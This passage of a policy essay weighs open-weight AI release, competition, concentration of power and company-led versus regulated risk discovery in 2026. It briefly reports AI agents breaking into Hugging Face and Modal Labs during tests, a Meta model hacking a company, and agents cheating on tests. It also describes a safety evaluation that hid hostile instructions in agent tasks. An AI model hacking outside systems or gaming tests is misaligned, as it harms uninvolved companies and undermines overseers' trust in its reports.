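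Vaccine makers also cannot use the lag as software makers can, because they usually have to know which virus to target, whereas a programmer can search for a flaw before any attacker knows of it. Governments could still use those months for general precautions, such as stockpiling masks and setting up systems that detect outbreaks early. Amodei therefore has good reason to say that defence is slow. His argument is weaker when he claims that a model could let people make such a weapon quickly from widely available materials, which he presents as a worry and wants testing to settle.

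### What attackers have done so far

If open models helped attackers much more than defenders, one would expect attacks to increase after a powerful release. In an essay from early autumn 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, he wrote, and more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence of an increase in attacks. The lag of six to seven months that Lee and Barry measured casts some doubt on this comparison, because Mythos Preview did not yet exist that long before GLM-5.3's announcement in August.

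Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no rise by mid-September in attacks that use zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. He suggests that ordinary criminals don't need zero-days while so many computers still have flaws that are years old. If he is right, a model that finds new flaws adds little to crime for now, but a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself could add a great deal.

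In October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier essay but is nervous about it, and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works. The disclosures show that people are finding flaws faster, but not whether they used open or closed models to find them. Software companies that can send out a fix within days may benefit, while Papadatos's hospital, which cannot change its defences in a week, is more likely to be worse off.

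## Competition, independence and concentrated power

Many people would want companies to publish weights even if it made no difference to security. They argue that open models cost less, free users from dependence on one supplier, let them keep their data on their own machines, allow independent research, and prevent a few firms from gaining too much power. A government might secure some of these benefits by regulating access to closed models instead. For example, it could require a developer to serve customers on equal terms, give notice before withdrawing a model, or give outside researchers access.

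### Price, supply and data

Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a broad index of ability, at 60% of the price. Several companies can host and sell the same open model, and competition between them keeps its price down. Closed developers also compete with each other, but each controls the supply of its own model. Many buyers don't need the strongest model. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested open and closed models on 34 text-sorting tasks from political science, and models running on a researcher's own computer often came close to commercial services, especially on simpler tasks. Lower cost is therefore a good reason to publish capable models, but a weaker reason to publish the most dangerous ones.

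Dependence on one supplier is harder to solve by regulation. Three providers account for roughly 88% of US companies' use of AI through commercial interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the open-model developer Reflection. Those providers can change their terms. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) describes an Anthropic policy under which a model's answers could be made worse, without the customer being told, if the customer seemed to be using the model to train a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. A law could forbid such hidden changes, but customers would struggle to detect a breach.

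A 2026 Brookings essay considers how the EU's Open Internet Rules, which make internet providers treat all traffic equally, might apply to AI. Similar rules could protect a British hospital from an American developer that wanted to drop it as a customer, but not from the American government. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that after the June order against Anthropic, the UK began assessing what it would lose if British users were cut off from American models. A hospital with its own copy of an open model could keep using it during such an order, but the copy would not improve, and the hospital would still depend on some company to publish the next model.

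Open weights also let users with suitable hardware process confidential records without sending them to anyone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data and for regulated work. A clinic that rents an open model from a hosting company still sends its records to an outsider, just as it would with Claude. For many businesses, a closed developer's promise to delete their data is enough. But an organisation that may not let data leave its premises needs a model it can install there, and few closed developers want copies of their best weights on other people's machines.

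### What researchers can do with weights

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 250 publications that relied on having a model's weights and more than 130 that used closed models. It sorted the work into eight uses. Five are possible only with the weights, including compressing a model, combining it with another and continuing its general training. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings, mostly need the weights because closed services allow only limited forms of each. The eighth, prompting a model and studying its answers, works with both kinds of model.

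Even prompting a closed model can produce a result that nobody can check later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's performance changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. A closed service may also add hidden instructions, filters and search tools to the model, so a researcher cannot tell which part produced an answer. It may withhold the probabilities the model assigned to different answers, which a researcher would need to measure, for example, how confident the model was in a medical diagnosis.

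Developers also retire old models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Since 2023, nearly half of the papers had used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34% of all the papers using these companies' closed models relied on at least one that its developer had shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service.

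Regulation could fix part of this. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that developers let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available, and give assurances that they will do both. They knew of no company that did so. A law could require it, and could also make developers let approved researchers study the weights privately. pgasawa objects in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that in today's outside evaluations, the company decides who gets access, what they may examine and how much they publish. A public body could take over those decisions, but it might admit only a few dozen teams, whereas publishing the weights would let anyone study them, including a student whose idea no committee would have approved.

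Most research with open models uses small ones. Dong and colleagues found a median size of 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 350 times as many. Publishing small models therefore provides much of the research value at little risk. But some behaviour appears only in very large models, and researchers who study it need weights from near the frontier, many of which are Chinese. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

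### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

NVIDIA and 24 other organisations put most of these arguments to the US government in a letter signed on 24 July 2026. Eight days earlier, Moonshot had opened Kimi K3 to the public and promised to release its weights. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios then accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. There were also reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. On 23 July, nearly 200 startups appealed to the White House against a crackdown. Microsoft organised the 24 July letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first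 post on X.

The NVIDIA letter compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Its signatories claim that open models let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. Customers would keep control of their data and avoid being tied to one provider. The signatories also think openness can improve security, which is the claim in the letter that Amodei disputed most. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace.

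They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique and want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying.

| Main activity | The first 25 signatories | What open models could bring them |
|---|---|---|
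| Chips, computers and cloud services | Dell Technologies, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia | More demand for hardware and hosting |
| Developing open-weight models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to publish, and customers for related services |
| Sharing or ranking models | Arena, Hugging Face | More models and visitors on their sites |
| Software, services and industry | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Cheaper AI to use or build into products |
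| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the startups they fund |
| Nonprofit work and advocacy | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Progress for a cause they already support |

Some signatories fit more than one row. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, for example, also publish models.

Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed the NVIDIA letter over the first weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories within three days, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August. Microsoft, which hosts a copy of the letter, listed more than 270 on 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

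In Anthropic's reply of 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He and the signatories disagree less about a ban than about what should happen before release. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory tests, before anyone has been harmed, for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

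### Who profits

A company's business model helps predict its position on open weights, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes. If a model is free, customers can spend more on what they need to run it, most importantly chips, which Nvidia sells. Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT, compares closed developers to nineteenth-century railway companies. Investors paid for the tracks, but much of the benefit went to landowners, manufacturers and shippers such as Standard Oil.

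Closed developers have the opposite interest. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, Kahn reports, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A free model nearly as good as Claude would push its prices down. Amodei accepts that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. Companies don't always take the position their commercial interests suggest, though. OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though open models compete with their main products. Axios also notes that restrictions could hurt closed developers by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption.

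A financial interest is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't make the argument false. If Nvidia would praise open models whether or not they suited hospitals, a hospital learns nothing from the praise. But the hospital can check whether an open model runs on its own machines and keeps patient records in the building. Anthropic profits when customers avoid open models, but it is still true that nobody can recall published weights. The interest matters more when outsiders cannot check a claim, such as a company's account of unpublished tests on its own model. Concessions deserve extra trust because they go against the speaker's interest. Examples are the signatories' admission that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and Amodei's praise for harmless open models.

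### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or a few companies in it, gets rules written for its own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and warned that new models would queue for approval at "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Sacks has faced questions about his own interests, and Gizmodo reports that these have continued even though he and his investment firm say they have sold large parts of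 their AI holdings.

The usual argument is that rules raise everyone's costs, but large companies can bear them more easily. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that only rich firms such as Anthropic could afford independent testing. Catalini makes a similar point and adds that regulators may hurt open models, for example by limiting how capable they can be. He does not conclude that the safety concerns are insincere.

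Amodei answered in a post on X on 15 August 2026 that California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic has also asked for stricter tests of frontier models than of weaker ones, which would slow the leaders and help their challengers. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although big chains probably find compliance easier.

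A rough calculation supports Amodei on cost. If a full set of tests cost $5 million, that would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's yearly revenue and 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year. The difference favors Anthropic but is hardly enough to drive the smaller company out of the market. A university with a frontier model would find the tests much harder to afford, unless the government paid for them.

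An exemption for small companies does not help a large one that publishes its weights. Nobel and colleagues argued about SB 1047 that duties to monitor and update a model after release can be impossible to meet once other people hold copies. The restaurant comparison misses this problem. Any restaurant can follow a rule that staff must wash their hands, but a rule that staff must watch customers eat would close the takeaways. Sacks's charge is therefore strongest against rules that only a closed developer could obey, whatever their intent, and much weaker against a pre-release test that both open and closed developers could pass.

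### Does publishing a model spread power?

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Sacks also calls frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence. He accepts that the dangers are real, but recalls that there were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and that Americans later decided the protection did not justify the loss of freedom.

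This argument depends more than the others on releasing the strongest models. A business that wants low prices or wants to keep its data private can often use a model six months behind the frontier. But if one company has a much better model than everyone else, publishing older models may do little to limit its power.

Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate power, but he blames the enormous computing resources that strong models need. He thinks open weights help only somewhat, because they shift the advantage to whoever owns the most chips. Research by Dong and colleagues supports him, finding that the largest open models were the most unequally used across institutions. They scored each kind of model from 0, where all institutions use it equally, to 1, where a single institution accounts for all the use. In 2026, open models with more than 70 billion parameters scored 0.90, while those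 with up to 10 billion scored 0.82 to 0.83, about the same as closed models.

Once a large model is published, people who cannot run it themselves can rent it from a choice of hosting companies, so the developer no longer controls who may use it or at what price. Catalini thinks the hosts' power is easier to challenge than the developer's, because high prices for computing attract investors who build more capacity, though slowly. Until that capacity is built, a few owners of data centres could decide who gets to use the model at scale.

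Users of open weights also remain dependent on choices they cannot inspect. James Landay of Stanford HAI argues that without access to the training data, nobody can study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions. He says that if "open" means only downloadable, the world gets the "same concentration of power, different flag". Publishing the data would help outsiders study the model, but it would not give them the computing power to train a rival. Konwinski therefore proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private company.

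### One company or a thousand groups

In one hypothetical world, only one company holds the strongest model, and it has a 1% chance each year of seriously abusing it. In another, a thousand groups each hold a copy, and each has on average a 0.1% chance of doing so each year. Most of these groups are universities, businesses and public agencies, but a few are criminal gangs.

On average, there would then be one serious abuse every hundred years in the first world and one every year in the second. Spreading the model is safer only if the average abuse in the second world does less than a hundredth of the harm of the average abuse in the first.

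The second world might be safer from some abuses. A company with no equal could use its model to dominate markets, manipulate elections or dictate terms to governments, and perhaps nobody could reverse the result. A group that tried this in the second world would face 999 others with the same model. But if a group used its copy to make and release a dangerous virus, the other 999 could not undo the release. The harm could be as great as if the company had done it, and the second world has a hundred times as many chances of it happening. Hacking falls somewhere between, because the damage depends on how quickly the other groups can repair their defences.

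Groups with the same model can still differ in power because they have different amounts of computing hardware. If a thousand groups have a copy but ten of them own 90% of the hardware, those ten can run far more copies and may be able to overpower the rest combined.

Auditors and courts could also constrain the single company. Amodei compares good institutions to courts, which can protect weak people from strong ones, and says that concentrating AI in a few hands or distributing it widely is a false choice. If auditors and courts cut the company's yearly chance of serious abuse from 1% to 0.1%, spreading the model would be safer only if the average abuse by someone with a copy did less than a thousandth of the harm of abuse by the company. But this protection fails if the government is the abuser. A government could take over a single company's model with one order, but if the model had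 been spread, it would have to find a thousand copies, some of them abroad.

In late 2026, a handful of companies compete at the frontier, and anyone can download models that are some months behind. The delay limits the number of people who can abuse the strongest models, and the downloadable models give everyone else something to study and compete with. This arrangement offers much less protection if a few months' lead is enough for one company, or the government that controls it, to gain power that nobody can take back.

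## The case for letting companies find the risks and decide

Developers usually decide alone whether a model is safe enough to release, and supporters of company-led risk discovery want to keep it that way. Under this policy, developers look for risks by testing their models and then watching how people use them, and legislators write rules once they can see what goes wrong.

Under this policy, hacking and fraud remain crimes, injured customers can sue, and a government can require companies to publish their safety tests and report accidents. But no official approves a model before its release. The policy doesn't favour open models over closed ones. A company can insist on making its own release decisions and keep every model closed, while someone who wants a public authority to approve frontier models might expect it to approve most of the open ones.

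When a company builds a model that helps doctors choose drug doses, its engineers know what text they trained it on and where it failed in testing. An official would have to learn this from them. Some faults will appear only after thousands of doctors have used the model for patients with unusual combinations of illnesses. A law written before then would rest on guesses and might make the company test for the wrong fault for years. Even without such a law, the company has reasons to be careful, because patients can sue and hospitals can switch to a competitor. If it is careless anyway, legislators can ban a practice once they have seen it do harm.

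The case rests on five claims: developers understand their models best, many risks appear only in use, early laws lock in wrong guesses, fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation keeps companies careful, and lawmakers can update the law after harm occurs.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei calls for binding laws but also clearly explains the worry about passing them too early. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be burdensome and ineffective. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma: people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that future models might help someone make biological weapons or might act dangerously on their own, but it didn't know what form these dangers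 would take or how best to test for them. Amodei saw a high risk that a detailed law would create pointless work and miss the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that would make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Legislators could use that evidence to write better-targeted laws later.

Amodei now thinks the evidence exists, mainly in the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He wants outside tests to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block releases. He thinks letting companies find the risks first was the right policy for a few years but no longer is.

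### Who has made the case, and what they want now

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on the American television programme *Meet the Press* on 14 May 2023 that he "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries" and that "there's no one in the government who could get it right" (Futurism, *What could possibly go wrong?*). *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation ...* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he hoped for an agreement among the main companies to avoid a "race to the bottom". Schmidt later sounded less confident in companies' judgement. In an interview published in February 2025, he said they were "trying to maximize their revenue" and that society lacked a consensus on right and wrong (New England News Collaborative, 2025).

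OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing gradually stronger models so that the company and the public can learn from each one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has changed his mind more than once about what the government should do. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that powerful models should need a licence. On 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to a transcript on Coconote.

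Cruz had already called the process heavy-handed, so we can't tell from Altman's answer what he thought of a lighter test before release. Still, Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) treated it as a reversal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed political mood.

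By the summer of 2026 Altman had moved back towards regulation. On 1 July he proposed a US-led international forum to set safety standards and analyse risks (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's global affairs chief praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

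Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is now closest to the original position. He had championed open release, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful because of the risks of superintelligence, according to Nolan (2025), *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. Meta kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume open releases, and two months later the company published Muse Spark Open.

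In the essay, Zuckerberg warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could help foreign competitors get ahead. He proposes that companies give the government access to new models still in training, along with engineers, so that officials could repair critical systems before the public got the finished model. On biological and chemical weapons, he notes that people have long been able to make harmful compounds and have rarely done so on a significant scale. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". He allows that a longer delay might be worthwhile when American companies are more than a few months ahead.

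Other opponents of early rules have argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took this position during the 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047. On that view, the law should hold a clinic responsible for relying on an unsafe dosing tool but should not regulate the general-purpose model inside it. By August 2026 Ng was accusing a few large laboratories of exaggerating the risks to win rules that favour them, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026).

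Jensen Huang's Nvidia and Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, signed the July 2026 letter on open weights. Its signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", applying to open models the claim that law should follow harm.

Hardly anyone among the leading closed developers still defends purely private decisions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release. But Hassabis would keep part of the older approach. He proposes an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to which companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The arrangement would become formal only once the tests had proved "effective and robust" (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for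 U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). This would let companies learn which tests work before those tests became compulsory.

### How a company decides

Since a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will respond if a model turns out to be dangerous. Zhang describes these as if-then commitments. A company chooses the harms it fears most, almost always including biological weapons and hacking, and sets capability thresholds for each. It might restrict a model to verified users if test results cross a lower threshold, or decide not to release it publicly at all if they cross a higher one.

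Suppose a company's hacking threshold is the ability to complete a simulated network attack without help. Its testers report that a new model succeeds in two of ten attempts. A safety committee then has to decide whether two successes cross the threshold, whether the planned filters are good enough, and whether to recommend a delay. Senior executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group did the committee's job before the release of gpt-oss.

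Frameworks of this kind have sometimes led a company to give up sales. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, although no law required it to. This is good evidence that a company can act on its own findings, at least when it is ahead of its competitors and can still sell other models.

Meta's independent directors will now approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg writes that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He encourages other companies to adopt the same arrangement, since their chief executives also have extensive authority over releases. But Zuckerberg, as Meta's founder, controls the company, and directors who owe their seats to his votes may find it hard to stop a release he wants.

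Zhang calls the real-world effectiveness of these commitments largely untested. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of the first serious tests of whether they hold under pressure. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta ...* (2026) reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the threshold OpenAI calls "critical", at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. Altman said the incident had also forced the company to pause its own model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. But by the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether the model met the threshold, and outsiders could not tell whether the company had acted to keep its promise or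 simply out of fear.

Thresholds also become less useful when tests stop giving clear answers. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that it might soon be difficult or impossible to show that a model was below the company's next threshold. A framework then has to specify what happens in case of doubt, and the people who resolve that doubt work for the company that wants to sell the model.

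### What developers know, and when they learn it

Developers know more than anyone else about how they trained a model, but they don't always know what it is doing. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected the July break-in, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. The agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI was testing for dangerous abilities and found one, as supporters of company-led discovery could point out, but the test harmed two companies that had not agreed to it.

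The British and American institutes now test frontier models for hacking ability, and the British one has published detailed measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones. This work weakens Schmidt's claim that nobody in government could get it right. The institutes still depend on developers for early access and technical help. A developer's superior knowledge is therefore a good reason to make it supply evidence, but a weaker reason to let it decide, just as a drug company's knowledge of its drug doesn't entitle it to approve the drug for sale.

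The claim that many risks appear only in use is much stronger, because rare faults are hard to find any other way. Suppose a model that advises on drug doses gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of finding the fault. A service with a million conversations a day would produce about ten such answers on its first day, and an attentive company could find and fix the fault within a week.

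By then, however, a few dozen patients might have received the wrong advice. Society accepts a similar risk with new drugs, whose rarest side effects doctors discover only after approval, because a regulator has already looked for the common ones. Learning from use suits faults that are frequent enough to notice and do limited harm. If the rare answer helped someone make a biological weapon, even one case could do unacceptable harm.

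SB 1047 supports the worry that early laws will guess wrong. The bill would have imposed duties that no publisher of frontier weights could meet, whether or not its drafters intended to ban open release. But legislators can make a law easier to correct by giving it an expiry date or letting an agency update its tests. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) call for AI regulation guided by humility and continuous learning. An early mistake does less lasting damage if the rule can change as evidence comes in, though companies then have to keep adapting to new requirements.

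### Profit, lawsuits and reputation

A company that finds a risk may still have good financial reasons to take it. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn its developer an extra $1 billion, and that the unfinished safety work leaves a 2% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice what the company would gain. But if the company would go bankrupt after losing $10 billion to lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is only $200 million, so releasing early gives it an expected net gain of $800 million.

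These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits to customers, which might justify the early release. The example still shows why liability works better for ordinary faults than for disasters. A developer can pay for the harm from a hundred wrong drug doses but not for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance would help, since insurers would charge careless companies more, but insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing an AI disaster.

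Competition makes delaying a release more damaging to a company. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage over competitors "incredibly valuable" because other companies copy innovations within months. He uses this to argue that the government should not delay releases, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a company will delay one voluntarily, since a month of extra testing could use up half of a two-month lead.

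Concern for their reputation has some effect on companies. Anthropic dropped its policy of secretly weakening some answers after researchers objected. But bad publicity doesn't always slow a company down. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg's essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company. The day he published it, Meta announced that it was opening the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and would open those of a version of Muse Spark within weeks (Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, 2026).

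The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws judged the summer's incidents more harshly. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026), they called reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". A defender of company-led discovery can answer that evidence is supposed to come before legislation under this policy. Legislators did have new evidence by September, but partly because the harm was limited and Hugging Face noticed it.

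### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately slow this work. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

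The signatories were writing about the speed of AI research, not about who should approve a release or whether weights should be public. But their reason for needing help is relevant here. They said every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right, a company could find a serious risk, understand it perfectly and still continue, because stopping would let a less careful competitor take the lead.

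Several of them described this pressure from the inside. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks to significantly raise the stakes of misuse, and worried that safety work would not keep up. The companies could try to agree on a slower pace, much as Schmidt suggested in 2023. But Geoff Penington, another OpenAI signatory, pointed out that this raises antitrust problems, since competition law restricts agreements between competitors. Even a voluntary slowdown might therefore need government permission.

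The statement is weaker evidence for compulsory approval of models than some of its supporters suggest, because someone could sign it and still want companies to decide on ordinary releases. It doesn't call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to didn't want one, only the option of slowing down later. The Decoder notes that the signatories don't all agree. When Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement a week later, he also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*), which goes well beyond what the employees had requested.

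The signatories were also a small minority. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's estimate, based on first-day signatures and LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and Google DeepMind's had signed. The rest did not necessarily disagree, since many may never have seen the statement, and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. Mowshowitz also noted that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously absent. If one major company ignored a slowdown, it would gain an advantage over the others.

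Critics suspected the signatories of advertising their products or seeking rules that would protect their employers. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replies that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. They could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger, and a slowdown would favour whichever company was ahead when it began. But the signatories were asking for a power that could restrain their own work, which makes a purely selfish motive less likely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that they had understated the risk.

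### Kimi K2.5 and the missing standard

In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without an accompanying safety evaluation. The European Open Source AI Index records that the company put the weights on Hugging Face under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence and published a paper about the model. According to Zhang, K2.5 had some of the best results of any model at searching and browsing the web as an agent.

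Moonshot may have tested K2.5 privately, but a hospital choosing a model could not tell whether it had passed an unpublished test or had never been tested. Researchers who wanted to know how much K2.5 would help an attacker had to test it themselves, after attackers could already download it.

An open developer can do much better than this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an unrelated family of six open models despite the similar name, includes a safety evaluation. Its developers gave every model the same 88 sets of safety questions, and another AI model graded 16,458 answers from each. They also tested K2-Horizon as an agent on 311 tasks in closed-off environments. Some tasks were plainly malicious, some hid hostile instructions in material the agent had to read, and in others the user escalated over several rounds. The rest were harmless, to check that the agent was still useful. The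 developers also gave the safety questions to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so readers can compare the models. Such results help a business choose a model, but they don't replace a worst-case test.

Companies vary so much because nobody makes them follow the same standard. As *Beyond the Binary* points out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. It cites Meta, which in 2025 published its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit it to publish one. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability in the weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI's caution therefore did little to limit what attackers could download.

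Companies have answered that they are writing shared standards themselves. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work in several standards groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, which it co-founded. Google proposed in June 2026 that an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, should set standards for frontier models and check voluntary audits (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*). At a G7 meeting that summer, AI executives offered governments a common framework for setting standards.

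Shared standards would make companies' results comparable and let a small developer copy a good test instead of inventing one. They would do less to restrain a company that ignores them. For that reason, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce the results.

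Moonshot's later conduct gives some support to the case for letting companies learn. Six months after K2.5, British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were public. In the autumn, Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model. The company had gone from publishing no safety evaluation to changing how it built a model, though no binding rule required it to. But K3.1 Pro's results in the UK institute's tests give little sign that removing the data made the model safer.

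### When a mistake cannot be corrected

Learning from use helps only if a company can act on what it learns, and a company that releases an open model can fully do that only with its next model. If harm appears, Meta can adjust its strategy, as Zuckerberg has promised, but that will not change the copies of Muse Spark Open that people have already downloaded.

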